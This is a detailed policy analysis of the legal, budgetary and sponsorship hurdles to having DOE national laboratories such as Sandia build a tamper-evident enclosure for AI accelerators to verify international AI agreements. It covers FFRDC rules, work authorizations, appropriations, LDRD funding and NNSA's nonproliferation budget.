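# Funding, mission and sponsorship barriers to national laboratory work on AI treaty verification

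## What the laboratories would be asked to do

AI treaty verification is the set of methods states can use to check one another's compliance with agreed limits on AI development or use. Several authors want the United States to develop these methods at the Department of Energy (DOE) national laboratories, whose staff built many of the seals, sensors and inspection procedures behind nuclear arms treaties. Companies and universities run the laboratories under government contract, and a sponsor (an agency or outside body) must request and pay for each piece of work. A federal agency can sponsor work only with money that Congress has provided and allows it to spend for that purpose. Secrecy rules also govern what laboratory staff can show to outsiders, including the other party to a treaty.

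President Donald Trump officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence" at the end of September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Newer federal documents may use that term, or the initials SI, for AI.

### What an agreement might limit

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) separates two kinds of nuclear verification that people writing about AI tend to treat as one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks inside countries that civilian nuclear programs stay civilian. In arms control verification, states check whether each other's behavior fits the limits they negotiated. AI treaty verification belongs with arms control, though it may borrow techniques from the IAEA.

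Most proposals limit computation. Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of specialized chips, called accelerators, running together for months. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that proposals start with computation because chips are physical objects, so states can put checkable controls on them more easily than on data or algorithms.

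*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through one such deal. The United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run above a set quantity of computation, and to conduct such runs only if the other side can monitor them. AI companies and cloud providers keep tamper-evident records of chip use. A jointly governed secretariat compares the records with chip inventories and asks for access when something looks wrong. Neither country has to cap its AI, but each gets warning of the other's large training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a far stricter draft treaty that would limit training itself and gather the vast majority of AI chips into declared, monitored facilities.

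Checking either deal involves two jobs, confirming that declared computing was what its owner said it was and that nobody is doing large-scale computing in secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organization RAND, describes both. Satellites can help with the second job. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

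At declared data centers, which inspectors can enter, the difficulty is determining what the chips have computed. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors. An inspector at an enrichment plant can measure how enriched the uranium is, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that permitted and forbidden computations leave no comparable physical trace. Inspectors therefore have to rely on instruments that monitored the chips while they ran, and need some assurance that the host has not interfered with those instruments since the last visit.

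Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed need years of research first. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-center computing are unverifiable today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to get around the technical methods until research has advanced substantially, and their list of open problems includes the design and manufacture of tamper-proof server enclosures. These are expert judgments drawn from literature and, in the RAND study, 18 interviews, and few of the devices exist to test. The three groups worked from different assumptions but reached much the same conclusion, that the hardware is not ready and somebody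 has to pay to develop it.

### The example: an enclosure that two rivals could trust

One piece of that work could be a three-year project at a DOE laboratory to design and build a tamper-evident enclosure for AI accelerators and test it against attacks. The enclosure would have to be good enough for two rival states to rely on. Each state would let the other attach monitoring devices to the chips in its declared data centers, and the enclosure would surround both the chips and the devices. If the host opened it to rewire a device or swap a chip, inspectors would see the damage at the next inspection.

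*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study commissioned by the British research funder ARIA, outlines a very similar project. The team would first learn how data centers protect and repair their machines. It would then survey existing seals, locks and camera systems, test the promising ones in realistic conditions, and ideally give the result to an outside "red team" that would try to break it. Petrie and Aarne think a design could be ready to deploy in one to three years. They estimate that adapting existing methods would take two to ten person-years, or at most three or four full-time staff over three years. The enclosure is one of four projects in a larger plan that they price at $10 million to $100 million. A version that two governments must both approve would presumably take more people than they estimate, but it would still be a small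 project.

An enclosure can go around one chip, a circuit board, a server tray or a whole rack. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because racks come in standard sizes, but they hold more chips, so one will fail sooner and someone will have to open the enclosure. Every legitimate repair is a chance to disguise tampering. A current accelerator can also give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure wall without giving an attacker a way in.

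Petrie and Aarne distinguish tamper-evident enclosures from tamper-responsive ones, which disable the chip when someone breaks in. Tamper evidence is enough for checking past behavior if inspectors can visit, and the seal can meet a lower standard. Attackers have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, but defeating seals undetected across a large share of a data center would be much harder than defeating one on a bench.

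Getting both sides to trust the box is difficult. The host will worry that it conceals a listening device or an off switch, while the inspecting state will worry that the host has secretly worked out how to open it. To reassure the host, Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design and letting outsiders verify that the hardware matches it. Yet they also observe that makers of secure hardware commonly depend on keeping their methods secret, and that state-backed attackers can probably compromise the best enclosures now available. The project therefore needs attackers as skilled as a rival's intelligence service to test the box, but it also needs to show the rival enough of the result to be believed, and these needs conflict, particularly inside a weapons laboratory.

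### Why people look to DOE

DOE owns 17 national laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, come under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, nonproliferation and naval reactors. Contractors, not NNSA civil servants, run these laboratories. Sandia's operator, for instance, is a wholly owned subsidiary of Honeywell (Sandia National Laboratories, *2026 Labs Accomplishments*, 2026). The operator works under a management and operating contract, and federal rules for research centers of this type restrict what other work it may accept.

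The National Academies' *MDV at the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (monitoring, detection and verification) contains five profiles that give the best short account of what the laboratories know about verification. Sandia's work comes closest to the enclosure project. It develops tags and seals for current and future arms control treaties, tests new ideas in US-sponsored exercises with foreign partners, and has trained IAEA inspectors for decades. It also fabricates radiation-hardened microelectronics, so it has some experience making chips. Its researchers work on detecting nuclear tests that a state has tried to hide.

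The other profiles cover the rest of an inspection system. Los Alamos concentrates on authenticating and protecting data, which an inspector needs when the host has had custody of the instruments. Livermore's staff supported United Nations and IAEA verification teams in Iraq and North Korea and helped develop on-site inspection for the nuclear test ban treaty. Oak Ridge, a DOE laboratory outside NNSA, uses a working reactor and a processing facility as a test bed, where researchers combine several kinds of external signal with the operator's declarations to characterize operations. Checking declared computing at a data center would involve much the same work.

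The profiles warrant some caution because they draw on information that the laboratories themselves supplied in September 2020. They also describe AI only as a tool for analyzing data, not as something to inspect. Data center operators and chip designers know how often a rack of accelerators needs repair and how to cool one inside a locked box, but Sandia would not learn this from its experience with seals on nuclear material.

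*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* is the most specific about where the work would be done. It recommends a designated treaty verification project inside a DOE laboratory and suggests Sandia, because "Remote Sensing and Verification" is already among its research priorities. It proposes a defense contract with Nvidia to supply the missing chip expertise. It also expects the verification team to need less stringent clearances than the people building advanced AI, because verification technology is less sensitive. That may be true of a published enclosure design, but it is less plausible for the attack tests, because their results would amount to instructions for cheating.

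### Permission and money come in separate laws

Congress controls federal programs through authorization acts, which set up a program or limit what it may do, and appropriation acts, which provide money. NNSA gets its authorization from the annual defense authorization act and its money from the energy and water appropriation act. Different committees write these two acts.

The enclosure project could therefore fail even with supporters in Congress. Lawmakers could authorize an AI verification program but appropriate no money for it, or they could put ample money into an NNSA account while an authorization act forbids NNSA to spend it on this kind of AI work.

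### No treaty has created the demand

No binding treaty between states limits the training of advanced AI models or gives one state the right to inspect another's data centers. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, opened for signature in 2024, does not cap computation or provide for such inspections. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the September 2026 accord between Trump and six AI companies is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. No foreign state is a party to it.

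There is political interest, but it does not oblige any agency to buy an enclosure. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 urging the US government to back international efforts to pace automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it, though the Center for American Progress notes that the letter left the pacing mechanisms undefined. The think tank IFP wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Nuclear arms control is also in poor shape. New START, which limited US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes nuclear-armed states as investing in deterrence over cooperation.

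Harack and colleagues argue that verification technology can be developed before political conditions are favorable and can change them. Late in the Cold War, better ways of checking missiles widened the range of deals negotiators could consider, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eventually followed. Panda and McKeon also advise preparing the technical work now, even though they think the main obstacles to nuclear verification have always been political. Daley is more guarded, arguing that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint and that a country expecting to win an AI race outright has little reason to accept monitoring. Better instruments also would not settle how much doubt a government should tolerate. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and Washington wanted seven. Both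 numbers were political judgments, and the talks did not produce a comprehensive ban.

The case for an early start rests mainly on lead time. If an enclosure takes up to three years to develop, and longer to install, negotiators cannot wait until talks begin to order one. That is a reason to develop it in advance, but a sponsor would have to be willing to pay for an enclosure that may never be used.

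### What the enclosure project would need

Before the laboratory could start work, and before the finished enclosure could reach a rival's inspectors, the project would need most of the following:

- A sponsor that asks for the enclosure and has money it may lawfully spend on it.
- If the sponsor is NNSA's nonproliferation research program, a place in a budget that Congress provides for detecting and verifying nuclear activities.
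- A way to satisfy or amend section 4816 of the Atomic Energy Defense Act, which limits NNSA's AI money to nuclear security missions.
- If the money comes from outside DOE, the department's approval of a Strategic Partnership Project, its term for work that an outside sponsor pays for, normally at full cost.
- Classification rulings on the design and on the attack results, plus approval for foreign nationals to examine the hardware.
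- A request from the State Department, or at least its agreement, since offering the enclosure to a rival is an act of foreign policy.
- Legislation from Congress wherever existing law or existing money falls short.

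## Why a laboratory needs a sponsor and a budget line

Staff at a DOE laboratory bill their hours to charge codes, which are account numbers for approved and funded work. An engineer at Sandia with a good idea for the enclosure normally has no code to bill until the work has a sponsor, a signed work authorization and money that Congress appropriated for a matching purpose. The main exception is Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), a capped share of the budget that each laboratory spends on projects it chooses.

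### What the laboratories may work on

Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). An FFRDC has access to sensitive government data and other companies' proprietary information, and in return it accepts limits on its business. Those limits were in section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, until a 2025 rewrite moved them to subpart 35.4 (Crowell & Moring, *FAR Part 35 Crosswalk*). Some DOE contract clauses still cite the old number.

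"Sponsor" has a narrower meaning in the regulation than in everyday laboratory use. It means the agency responsible for the whole center, which for these laboratories is DOE. If the State Department requested and paid for the enclosure, it would still be a "nonsponsor" under the regulation.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 35* (2025) requires DOE and each laboratory operator to have a written sponsoring agreement that defines the laboratory's mission and specifies whether it may accept work from other organizations. The agreement lasts up to five years, and DOE must review the need for the laboratory before renewing it. All work must fit the laboratory's "purpose, mission, general scope of effort, or special competency".

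The last two words of that test make it easier for the enclosure to qualify. Inspecting AI data centers is not a traditional Sandia mission, but Sandia has long experience with tamper-evident seals for arms control, and DOE could reasonably treat an enclosure for AI chips as a new use of that competency. If DOE's lawyers disagreed, the department could change Sandia's basic mission, though that would take a lot of procedure for one small project. DOE would first have to confirm that no existing source could do the work as effectively, publish a notice at least 90 days ahead, inform the White House science office and get the Secretary's approval.

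The rules on competition could cause more trouble. An FFRDC may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms, and it may not bid against them for federal contracts. Agencies other than DOE can use a laboratory only for work that the private sector does not offer, and they must document that the work meets this condition. Companies already sell tamper-resistant hardware, so if the State Department wanted only locked server cabinets, it should buy them from a company. Using a laboratory is easier to justify for the parts of the project that no vendor sells, such as testing by people who know how intelligence services defeat seals.

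The regulation also bars FFRDCs from quantity production unless legislation authorizes it. Sandia could build prototype enclosures and test them against attack, but a company would probably have to manufacture the thousands that a treaty might need.

### From a proposal to a charge code

For a DOE laboratory, the management and operating contract is also the sponsoring agreement. Under DOE's standard clause, the Department of Energy Acquisition Regulation's *Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement* (2024), only the contracting officer, a federal official with authority to commit the government, can place work on the contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulations System's *Sponsoring agreements* requires the contract's statement of work to define the laboratory's purpose and mission.

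Under the Department of Energy Acquisition Regulation's *970.1170-1 Policy*, the statement of work describes the laboratory's work in deliberately general terms. DOE then assigns individual jobs through work authorizations, which it must issue before the laboratory starts work or incurs any cost. A statement of work that mentions treaty verification would therefore permit the enclosure but not fund it.

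The Department of Energy's *Work Authorization System* (2005), numbered Order 412.1A and last amended in 2014, sets out the procedure. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) counts about 58 directives that DOE revised or cancelled in a first phase, released in August 2026. Order 412.1A seems to remain in effect, since it still appears in Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* (2026), the list of directives that bind DOE's particle physics laboratory in Illinois, which Fermilab updated on August 18.

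For the enclosure, the steps would run roughly as follows:

1. The Sandia team writes a work proposal. DOE's sample form asks for the purpose, the staff-years, the milestones and the cost, with columns for the budget year and the two years after it. A program office in Washington can also ask for a proposal.
2. The DOE field office that oversees the laboratory checks the proposal against the program's guidance and forwards it to the program office.
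3. If the program office wants the work and has money for it, an official there prepares a work authorization. It contains a statement of work, deliverables, dates, a funding level and a "budget and reporting code", which ties the job to a particular part of DOE's budget.
4. The field office confirms that the work is within the laboratory's mission and does not duplicate another job. The contracting officer then adds the money to the contract through a signed modification, and the operator signs the authorization.
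5. The laboratory's finance staff open a charge code.

Under the order, work cannot begin until the operator has received both the money and the authorization. A program manager's enthusiastic email is neither.

A laboratory could start AI verification work informally under an existing assignment. The order directs program offices to combine related assignments at the highest appropriate level, and it lets the operator move people and money between tasks within an assignment. An NNSA program manager who already pays Sandia for work on seals could therefore let some of that money go toward AI hardware, if the statement of work is broad enough. Many small efforts probably start this way. But the arrangement would depend on one official's goodwill, and the operator has reason to be careful. NNSA's *LANL 2020 Performance Evaluation Report* (2023), for example, graded the operator of Los Alamos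 on whether it delivered its authorized nonproliferation work on cost, scope and schedule.

DOE already sends AI money to laboratories through work authorizations. Fermilab's contract gained a clause in July 2026 for awards under the Genesis Mission, DOE's program to apply AI to science. According to Fermilab's *Contractor's Obligations Regarding Funding Opportunity Announcement DE-FOA-0003612 Genesis Mission* (2026), the work authorization sets the milestones, and if DOE terminates the award, it can withhold any undistributed money.

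AI funding might carry conditions like those in the same clause. Recipients whose projects are not open research need DOE's written approval before giving non-public data to entities under Chinese or Russian control, although they may license their inventions freely to the general public. Under such terms, Sandia could publish the enclosure design but could not share unpublished test results with Chinese inspectors without DOE's approval. The terms apply only to this funding call, so an enclosure program could negotiate different ones.

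### Money has to match its purpose

The budget code matters because agencies may spend appropriations only on the purposes for which Congress made them, under a statute that dates to 1809 and is now section 1301(a) of title 31 of the U.S. Code. Congress rarely lists every expense, so the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, applies a three-part test. The expense must be logically related to the appropriation, no other law may prohibit it, and no other appropriation may cover it more specifically.

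Suppose an official in DOE's Office of Science, which pays for basic research, had $4 million left to spend on AI treaty verification. The office could probably support research on how materials record damage. A finished enclosure for treaty inspectors would be much harder to justify as basic science, particularly since NNSA has a separate account for verification technology. That NNSA nonproliferation account is a closer match, but its research money is for nuclear verification, and section 4816's limit on AI spending would still apply. The State Department could pay through a Strategic Partnership Project, but its own appropriation would also have to permit the work.

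Officials take this seriously because they can face personal consequences for mistakes. An agency that charges the wrong account has to move the cost to the right one. If the right account is empty, or no account fits, the agency may have violated the Antideficiency Act, which bars spending beyond what Congress has provided and carries criminal penalties for knowing and willful violations. The Department of Energy's current procedures for controlling funds are in *Budget Planning, Formulation, Execution, and Departmental Performance Management* (2026), which replaced an earlier order in August 2026.

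A cautious program manager will therefore want something in writing that connects AI verification to the account, such as a line in the budget request or a sentence in a committee report. Without it, even a manager who likes the idea is safer refusing to fund the work.

### The money laboratories direct themselves

Laboratory-directed research and development (LDRD) lets a laboratory start research without first persuading a program office. The statute, recodified as *Laboratory-directed research and development programs* (2025), allows the laboratory's director to select the projects, but their purpose must be to keep the laboratory strong in "defense-related scientific disciplines".

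The Secretary of Energy must allot laboratory-directed research and development (LDRD) between 5 and 7 percent of the money that DOE gives an NNSA laboratory for national security activities. A separate provision in the U.S. Code, *Funding for Laboratory Directed Research and Development*, caps LDRD at 6 percent of what laboratories receive through energy and water appropriations acts. NNSA laboratories get most of their DOE money through those acts, so the practical range appears to be 5 to 6 percent.

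Laboratories fund Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) through overhead. Each adds a uniform percentage to the cost of nearly all its work, including work for outside agencies, and pools the proceeds. The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026) put the total at $1.01 billion across 2,648 projects at all 17 laboratories. In fiscal 2021, according to the department's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development Annual Reports*, it was $734 million across 2,394 projects. Spending therefore grew by 37 percent in four years, and the number of projects by 11 percent. Most of the increase in spending came before fiscal 2025, since the *FY 2024 DOE LDRD Report to Congress* (2026) recorded $986 million.

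The three NNSA laboratories account for two-thirds of the fiscal 2025 total:

| Laboratory | LDRD spending | Rate charged | Projects | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | $265.4 million | 5.48% | 536 | $495,000 |
| Los Alamos | $227.3 million | 5.54% | 443 | $513,000 |
| Livermore | $176.8 million | 5.92% | 247 | $716,000 |
| All three | $669.5 million | 5.61% | 1,226 | $546,000 |

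The averages are a year's spending divided by the number of projects. They understate the full-year cost of a project because some projects began or ended mid-year. They also mix postdocs' small studies with large strategic efforts.

In August 2026, the Department of Energy's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026), Order 413.2D, replaced the 2018 version. Under the old order, DOE had to review and concur with every project before work began. Now the local DOE office approves the laboratory's overall program plan at least every five years and does not have to approve individual projects. The new order binds a laboratory's operator only once it is added to the operator's contract, which took 13 days at Fermilab. After that, a laboratory director could approve a study of AI enclosures without seeking approval from Washington.

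Projects must still be at the forefront of science and technology relevant to DOE or NNSA missions. They are "normally" fairly small and last no more than 36 months. Experimental development counts, so a team can build a prototype. But the order also has several prohibitions, and laboratories may not use LDRD money to:

- supplement or replace money for a specific task that DOE or another customer already funds, or for which Congress or DOE has set a limit;
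- begin a project that will need other money to reach its technical goals, unless legislation allows it or the other money comes through a technology transfer arrangement such as a cooperative research agreement with a company;
- pay for construction projects, or for general-purpose equipment that the project does not clearly need.

Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) has always been hard to reconcile with the principle that money should be spent where Congress directed it. In their report on the fiscal 2004 energy and water bill, reprinted by the Department of Energy (DOE), House appropriators complained that laboratory directors could pool defense and non-defense money at will. Only slightly more than half of the laboratories' outside customers told the committee's investigators that they could reliably certify LDRD as consistent with their own appropriations, but most signed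 the certification anyway because they saw no alternative. Three years earlier, the House committee had tried to hold LDRD to about $200 million, when DOE expected the laboratories to spend $300 million, and to make DOE request the money separately in each appropriation account. In fiscal 2025, outside customers supplied about a sixth of the costs on which laboratories charged LDRD.

Congress has since made LDRD more secure by setting the 5 percent floor in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2016. Even so, a director who used the money for something Congress had declined to fund would be taking a risk, because DOE sends lawmakers a list of LDRD projects every year.

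### Pricing the enclosure team

An enclosure that two governments must approve would probably take more work than the upper end of Petrie and Aarne's estimate, because it needs more testing and documentation. A team of eight seems plausible for the three-year project, for a total of 24 person-years. The team might have two specialists in seals, two mechanical and thermal engineers, two electronics engineers and two people who work only on trying to break into the enclosure.

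A sponsor would pay a "fully burdened" rate for each of them, which includes salary and benefits plus a share of buildings, security, administration and LDRD. The laboratories do not publish a standard rate, and rates differ by site and skill. At an assumed $500,000 per person-year, the team would cost $4 million a year and $12 million in all. The total would be $9.6 million at a rate of $400,000 and $14.4 million at $600,000. These figures exclude servers to test, prototypes to destroy and an outside red team.

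At Sandia's fiscal 2025 rate, about $620,000 of the $12 million would go into the LDRD pool, so a State Department official who paid for the enclosure would also be paying for other people's research.

An average LDRD project at the three NNSA laboratories costs $546,000 a year, or about $1.6 million over three years. The enclosure team would cost about seven times as much. This conclusion hardly depends on the assumed cost per person, because an average project could support eight people only if each cost no more than about $68,000 a year, including all overheads. The gap is slightly smaller than it looks, since laboratories may not charge general and administrative overhead to LDRD projects, so each dollar pays for more research.

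### How far LDRD could take the enclosure

The cost alone would not stop a determined director. Four million dollars is 1.5 percent of what Sandia spent on LDRD in fiscal 2025, and describing projects as "normally" small does not set a legal limit on their size. But the order expects a significant number of projects to come from individual researchers or small teams, and a proposal for eight people would compete with several ordinary projects for the same money.

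A smaller start is much more realistic. An average LDRD project could pay for one researcher and some part-time help for three years, or a little over three person-years. That falls within Petrie and Aarne's estimate for adapting existing methods. A Sandia team that size could survey existing seals, wrap the best candidate around a single server tray, run the tray hot and have colleagues try to open it undetected. LDRD could therefore start the work and could plausibly produce a working prototype.

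The proposal would need careful wording, because the team has to be able to reach its technical goals with LDRD money alone. It could promise to find out whether an enclosure can shed 1,200 watts of heat and still record every opening, but not to produce an enclosure that China will accept, since that would require diplomats, foreign inspectors and far more testing than the project could afford. A cooperative agreement with a chip maker or data center operator would help, because the order lets a partner's money count toward the project's goals and the partner would bring the knowledge of chips and cooling that Sandia lacks.

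LDRD work paid for with weapons money must also support DOE's national security mission, under the U.S. Code's *Limitations on use of funds for laboratory directed research and development purposes* (2025). A proposal about tamper-evident enclosures in general, with warhead containers as one use and AI servers as another, would meet that requirement more easily than one about AI treaties. The description would also be honest, since much of the engineering is the same.

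The project would normally need a sponsor after 36 months at most. An ordinary LDRD project could not cover attack tests on many copies of the enclosure, repair trials in a working data center or a version for foreign experts to examine. The State Department cannot commission any of this work through LDRD, because the laboratory's director chooses the projects. Once a sponsor took over, the laboratory could not use LDRD to fill a gap in that sponsor's budget for the same task. The sponsor's first budget request would therefore have to cover the full cost of the work it wanted next.

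## How NNSA's nonproliferation research budget is set and assigned

The enclosure's most likely sponsor within DOE is NNSA's nonproliferation organization, which already pays laboratories to develop seals, sensors and inspection methods. Congress funds it through a single account, Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation (DNN), which received $2.367 billion for fiscal 2026. In April 2026, NNSA requested $2.390 billion for fiscal 2027. An eight-person enclosure team would cost about $4 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of the account. The obstacle is that Congress provides the money for nuclear work, and NNSA divides it among programs that don't obviously cover AI hardware.

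### The account and the fiscal 2027 request

The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* proposes appropriations language that would fund expenses "necessary for defense nuclear nonproliferation activities" and keep the money available until NNSA spends it. The lack of an expiry date suits a three-year project, but the word "nuclear" makes it harder to justify spending the money on AI treaty verification.

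NNSA applies the phrase with some flexibility. Its verification work covers limits on chemical weapons as well as on warheads and the material inside them, so a lawyer could look there for a precedent. But the account has long covered weapons of mass destruction, which include chemical weapons but not AI chips. Section 4816 also limits AI spending separately, so reading the account broadly would not be enough.

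About a third of the 2027 request, $819.0 million, would go to the DNN research program. Counterterrorism and emergency response would get $685.6 million, and programs that secure nuclear and radioactive material abroad and stop smuggling would get $390.6 million. Another $265.8 million would pay for removing or disposing of weapons-usable material. The Office of Nonproliferation and Arms Control, which handles policy and works with inspectors, would get $214.5 million. The remaining $14.1 million would go to pensions.

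According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026), NNSA requested $7.4 billion more for fiscal 2027 than it received in fiscal 2026, an increase of 29 percent. Only $22.6 million of the increase was for the Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation (DNN) account.

By July 14, 2026, the armed services committees in both chambers had approved bills that would authorize the full DNN request. But the House Appropriations Committee had approved $2.08 billion, 13 percent less than NNSA requested, and the Senate Appropriations Committee had not yet produced a bill. House appropriators explained that they wanted to make foreign countries less dependent on the United States and to narrow the work on securing material abroad.

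Congress sometimes provides more than NNSA requests. NNSA requested $746.7 million for the research program in the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification*, and Congress provided $808.8 million.

### Four research subprograms

The research program has four parts. The table shows their funding and how much of the 2027 request NNSA plans to spend at Sandia.

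| Subprogram | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | Planned for Sandia | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Detonation Detection | $309.0 million | $318.4 million | $99.8 million | Build satellite sensors and improve seismic and radioactive-particle detection of nuclear explosions |
| Proliferation Detection | $300.0 million | $296.2 million | $35.4 million | Find and characterize foreign nuclear weapons programs, and track nuclear material |
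| Nonproliferation Stewardship Program | $162.0 million | $174.4 million | $0.4 million | Maintain expertise and test facilities in uranium, plutonium and weapons development |
| Forensics R&D | $37.8 million | $30.0 million | $1.1 million | Trace the origin of nuclear material and devices |
| Total | $808.8 million | $819.0 million | $136.7 million | |

Much of this money is unavailable for new ideas. Nuclear Detonation Detection builds satellite payloads on a schedule negotiated with the Space Force. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) reported that NNSA's detonation detection office spent only $29.2 million of its $196.6 million on early-stage research in fiscal 2020, and nearly all the rest on developing sensors. The stewardship program exists because few Americans still have hands-on experience of enriching uranium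 or developing weapons, and its $12.4 million increase would pay to upgrade a classified computer at Oak Ridge that models centrifuges.

Proliferation Detection is the only one of the four that could plausibly take on a tamper-evident enclosure for either warhead inspection equipment or a server tray. The Department of Energy divides the program's work into three areas: detecting weapons development and material production, monitoring weapons and countering terrorism, and "Nonproliferation Enabling Capabilities". The enclosure might fit in the third area, which supports technologies, including AI, that several programs and agencies can use.

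Four million dollars is 1.4 percent of the Proliferation Detection request but 11 percent of what the subprogram plans to spend at Sandia. A program manager would have to displace other work at Sandia or take the money from another laboratory. NNSA projects that the research program will grow by only 2 percent a year through fiscal 2031, which is too little to avoid this choice. But the project is small enough to fit inside an existing subprogram, so Congress might not have to create a new budget line.

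### How much pays for arms control verification

NNSA does not publish a figure for arms control verification, and its latest budget makes one harder to estimate. The Department of Energy's fiscal 2026 request listed Nuclear Verification as a separate line within the arms control office. That line received $73.6 million in fiscal 2024 and $70.8 million in fiscal 2025, and NNSA requested $65.2 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, NNSA replaced it with a $104.0 million line called Monitoring and Verification, which also covers support for the IAEA and verification in Iran.

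The Department of Energy restated its fiscal 2025 spending under the new headings, which allows a rough estimate of Nuclear Verification's funding. The restatement left the arms control office's total at $227.0 million and did not change the export control figure, but it raised civil nuclear cooperation by $46.9 million. If all of that increase came from the old IAEA safeguards line, Nuclear Verification made up 60 percent of the new combined line in fiscal 2025. The same share of the 2027 request would be about $62 million.

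Only part of Nuclear Verification's funding goes to arms control research. The office also trains inspectors, keeps teams ready to deploy to foreign nuclear facilities, and is refurbishing a warhead verification test facility at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles US warheads. In its 2021 study, the National Academies committee put the office's spending on technology development at only $10 million to $15 million a year.

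Proliferation Detection also supports some arms control research, but NNSA does not break out the amount. Adding the subprogram's whole request to the Monitoring and Verification line gives $400 million, which is far too high an estimate for this research because most of that money has other uses. Research on cooperative arms control verification probably costs tens of millions of dollars a year, but the published budgets do not support a more precise estimate.

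The enclosure would cost $4 million a year, which is half a percent of the research program's budget. It would be a much larger expense for the verification office, whose work most resembles the enclosure, because $4 million is 27 to 40 percent of what that office was spending on technology each year when the National Academies examined it.

### AI as a tool, a risk and a technology to protect

The Department of Energy mentions AI throughout its 2027 request, most often as a tool. The research program wants to use its large stores of data to train models that detect foreign nuclear weapons work. Its detonation specialists want models that can identify suspicious events quickly. The anti-smuggling program is adding machine learning to its detection work.

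NNSA also treats AI as a proliferation risk because adversaries might use it to make weapons development easier or to conceal that work. Nuclear Threat Science, part of the counterterrorism program, has the main responsibility for studying this risk. It assesses what advanced AI models know about nuclear weapons and whether AI tools could undermine current rules for protecting sensitive information. Nuclear Threat Science's budget would rise from $148.0 million to $200.1 million, but most of its work is on nuclear devices and materials, so only part of that money would go to AI.

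The arms control office sees AI as an American technology that needs protection from competitors. It plans to buy equipment and build up staff at the laboratories to support export controls on semiconductors and the machines that make them. These staff could help the enclosure team, which would need to know how accelerators work and how someone might modify them. But their job is to keep chip technology away from rivals, while a treaty program would have to let a rival's experts examine hardware.

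NNSA does not treat AI anywhere in the request as something a treaty might limit. The closest it comes is the arms control office's plan to address "new strategic stability challenges" that call for innovative monitoring. The examples it gives are novel weapon systems, nuclear-weapon-free zones and possible arms control with Russia, China or others, though a sympathetic official might stretch the phrase to cover a race to build advanced AI.

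House appropriators have come closer than NNSA to addressing the enclosure. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House committee's report on the 2027 bill encourages NNSA to prioritize sharing the laboratories' knowledge of tamper-resistant systems with commercial makers of AI hardware. The committee's report suggests public-private partnerships, cooperative research agreements and competitions. A cautious program manager could cite this as evidence that the committee considers the laboratories' skills relevant to AI chips.

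The committee's language would not be enough on its own, because the committee encouraged the work but did not order it, and wanted to help manufacturers, not treaty inspectors. The committee also proposed cutting the account that might pay for the work. The language would best support a cooperative agreement in which a chip maker helps Sandia design an enclosure that also protects the company's own products.

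### From a requirement to a laboratory task

Before funding a technology, a program manager usually wants a requirement, meaning a future user's statement of what the technology must do. Nuclear explosion monitoring has a demanding user in the Air Force Technical Applications Center, which runs the US detection network. The center gives laboratories and other partners a research roadmap that looks 20 years ahead, according to the 2021 National Academies study.

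The chain is less direct for arms control. National Security Council staff lead the process of writing instructions for negotiators, but the committee found that they had generally been less involved in deciding what verification technology the country needs. The White House science office coordinates a subcommittee that writes research plans for nuclear defense. The State Department leads on treaty policy and judges compliance, while the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency has carried out the inspections. None of these bodies is clearly responsible for AI data centers, so none has much reason to write a requirement for the enclosure.

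Even with a requirement, the project would not clearly belong to either of two NNSA offices. Agencies rate a technology's maturity on a nine-point scale of technology readiness levels. The research office mainly funds levels 1 to 4, from identifying basic principles to testing components together in a laboratory, although it takes satellite sensors to level 9, when the system is in use. The arms control office mainly funds levels 5 and 6. By level 6, researchers have demonstrated a prototype in realistic conditions.

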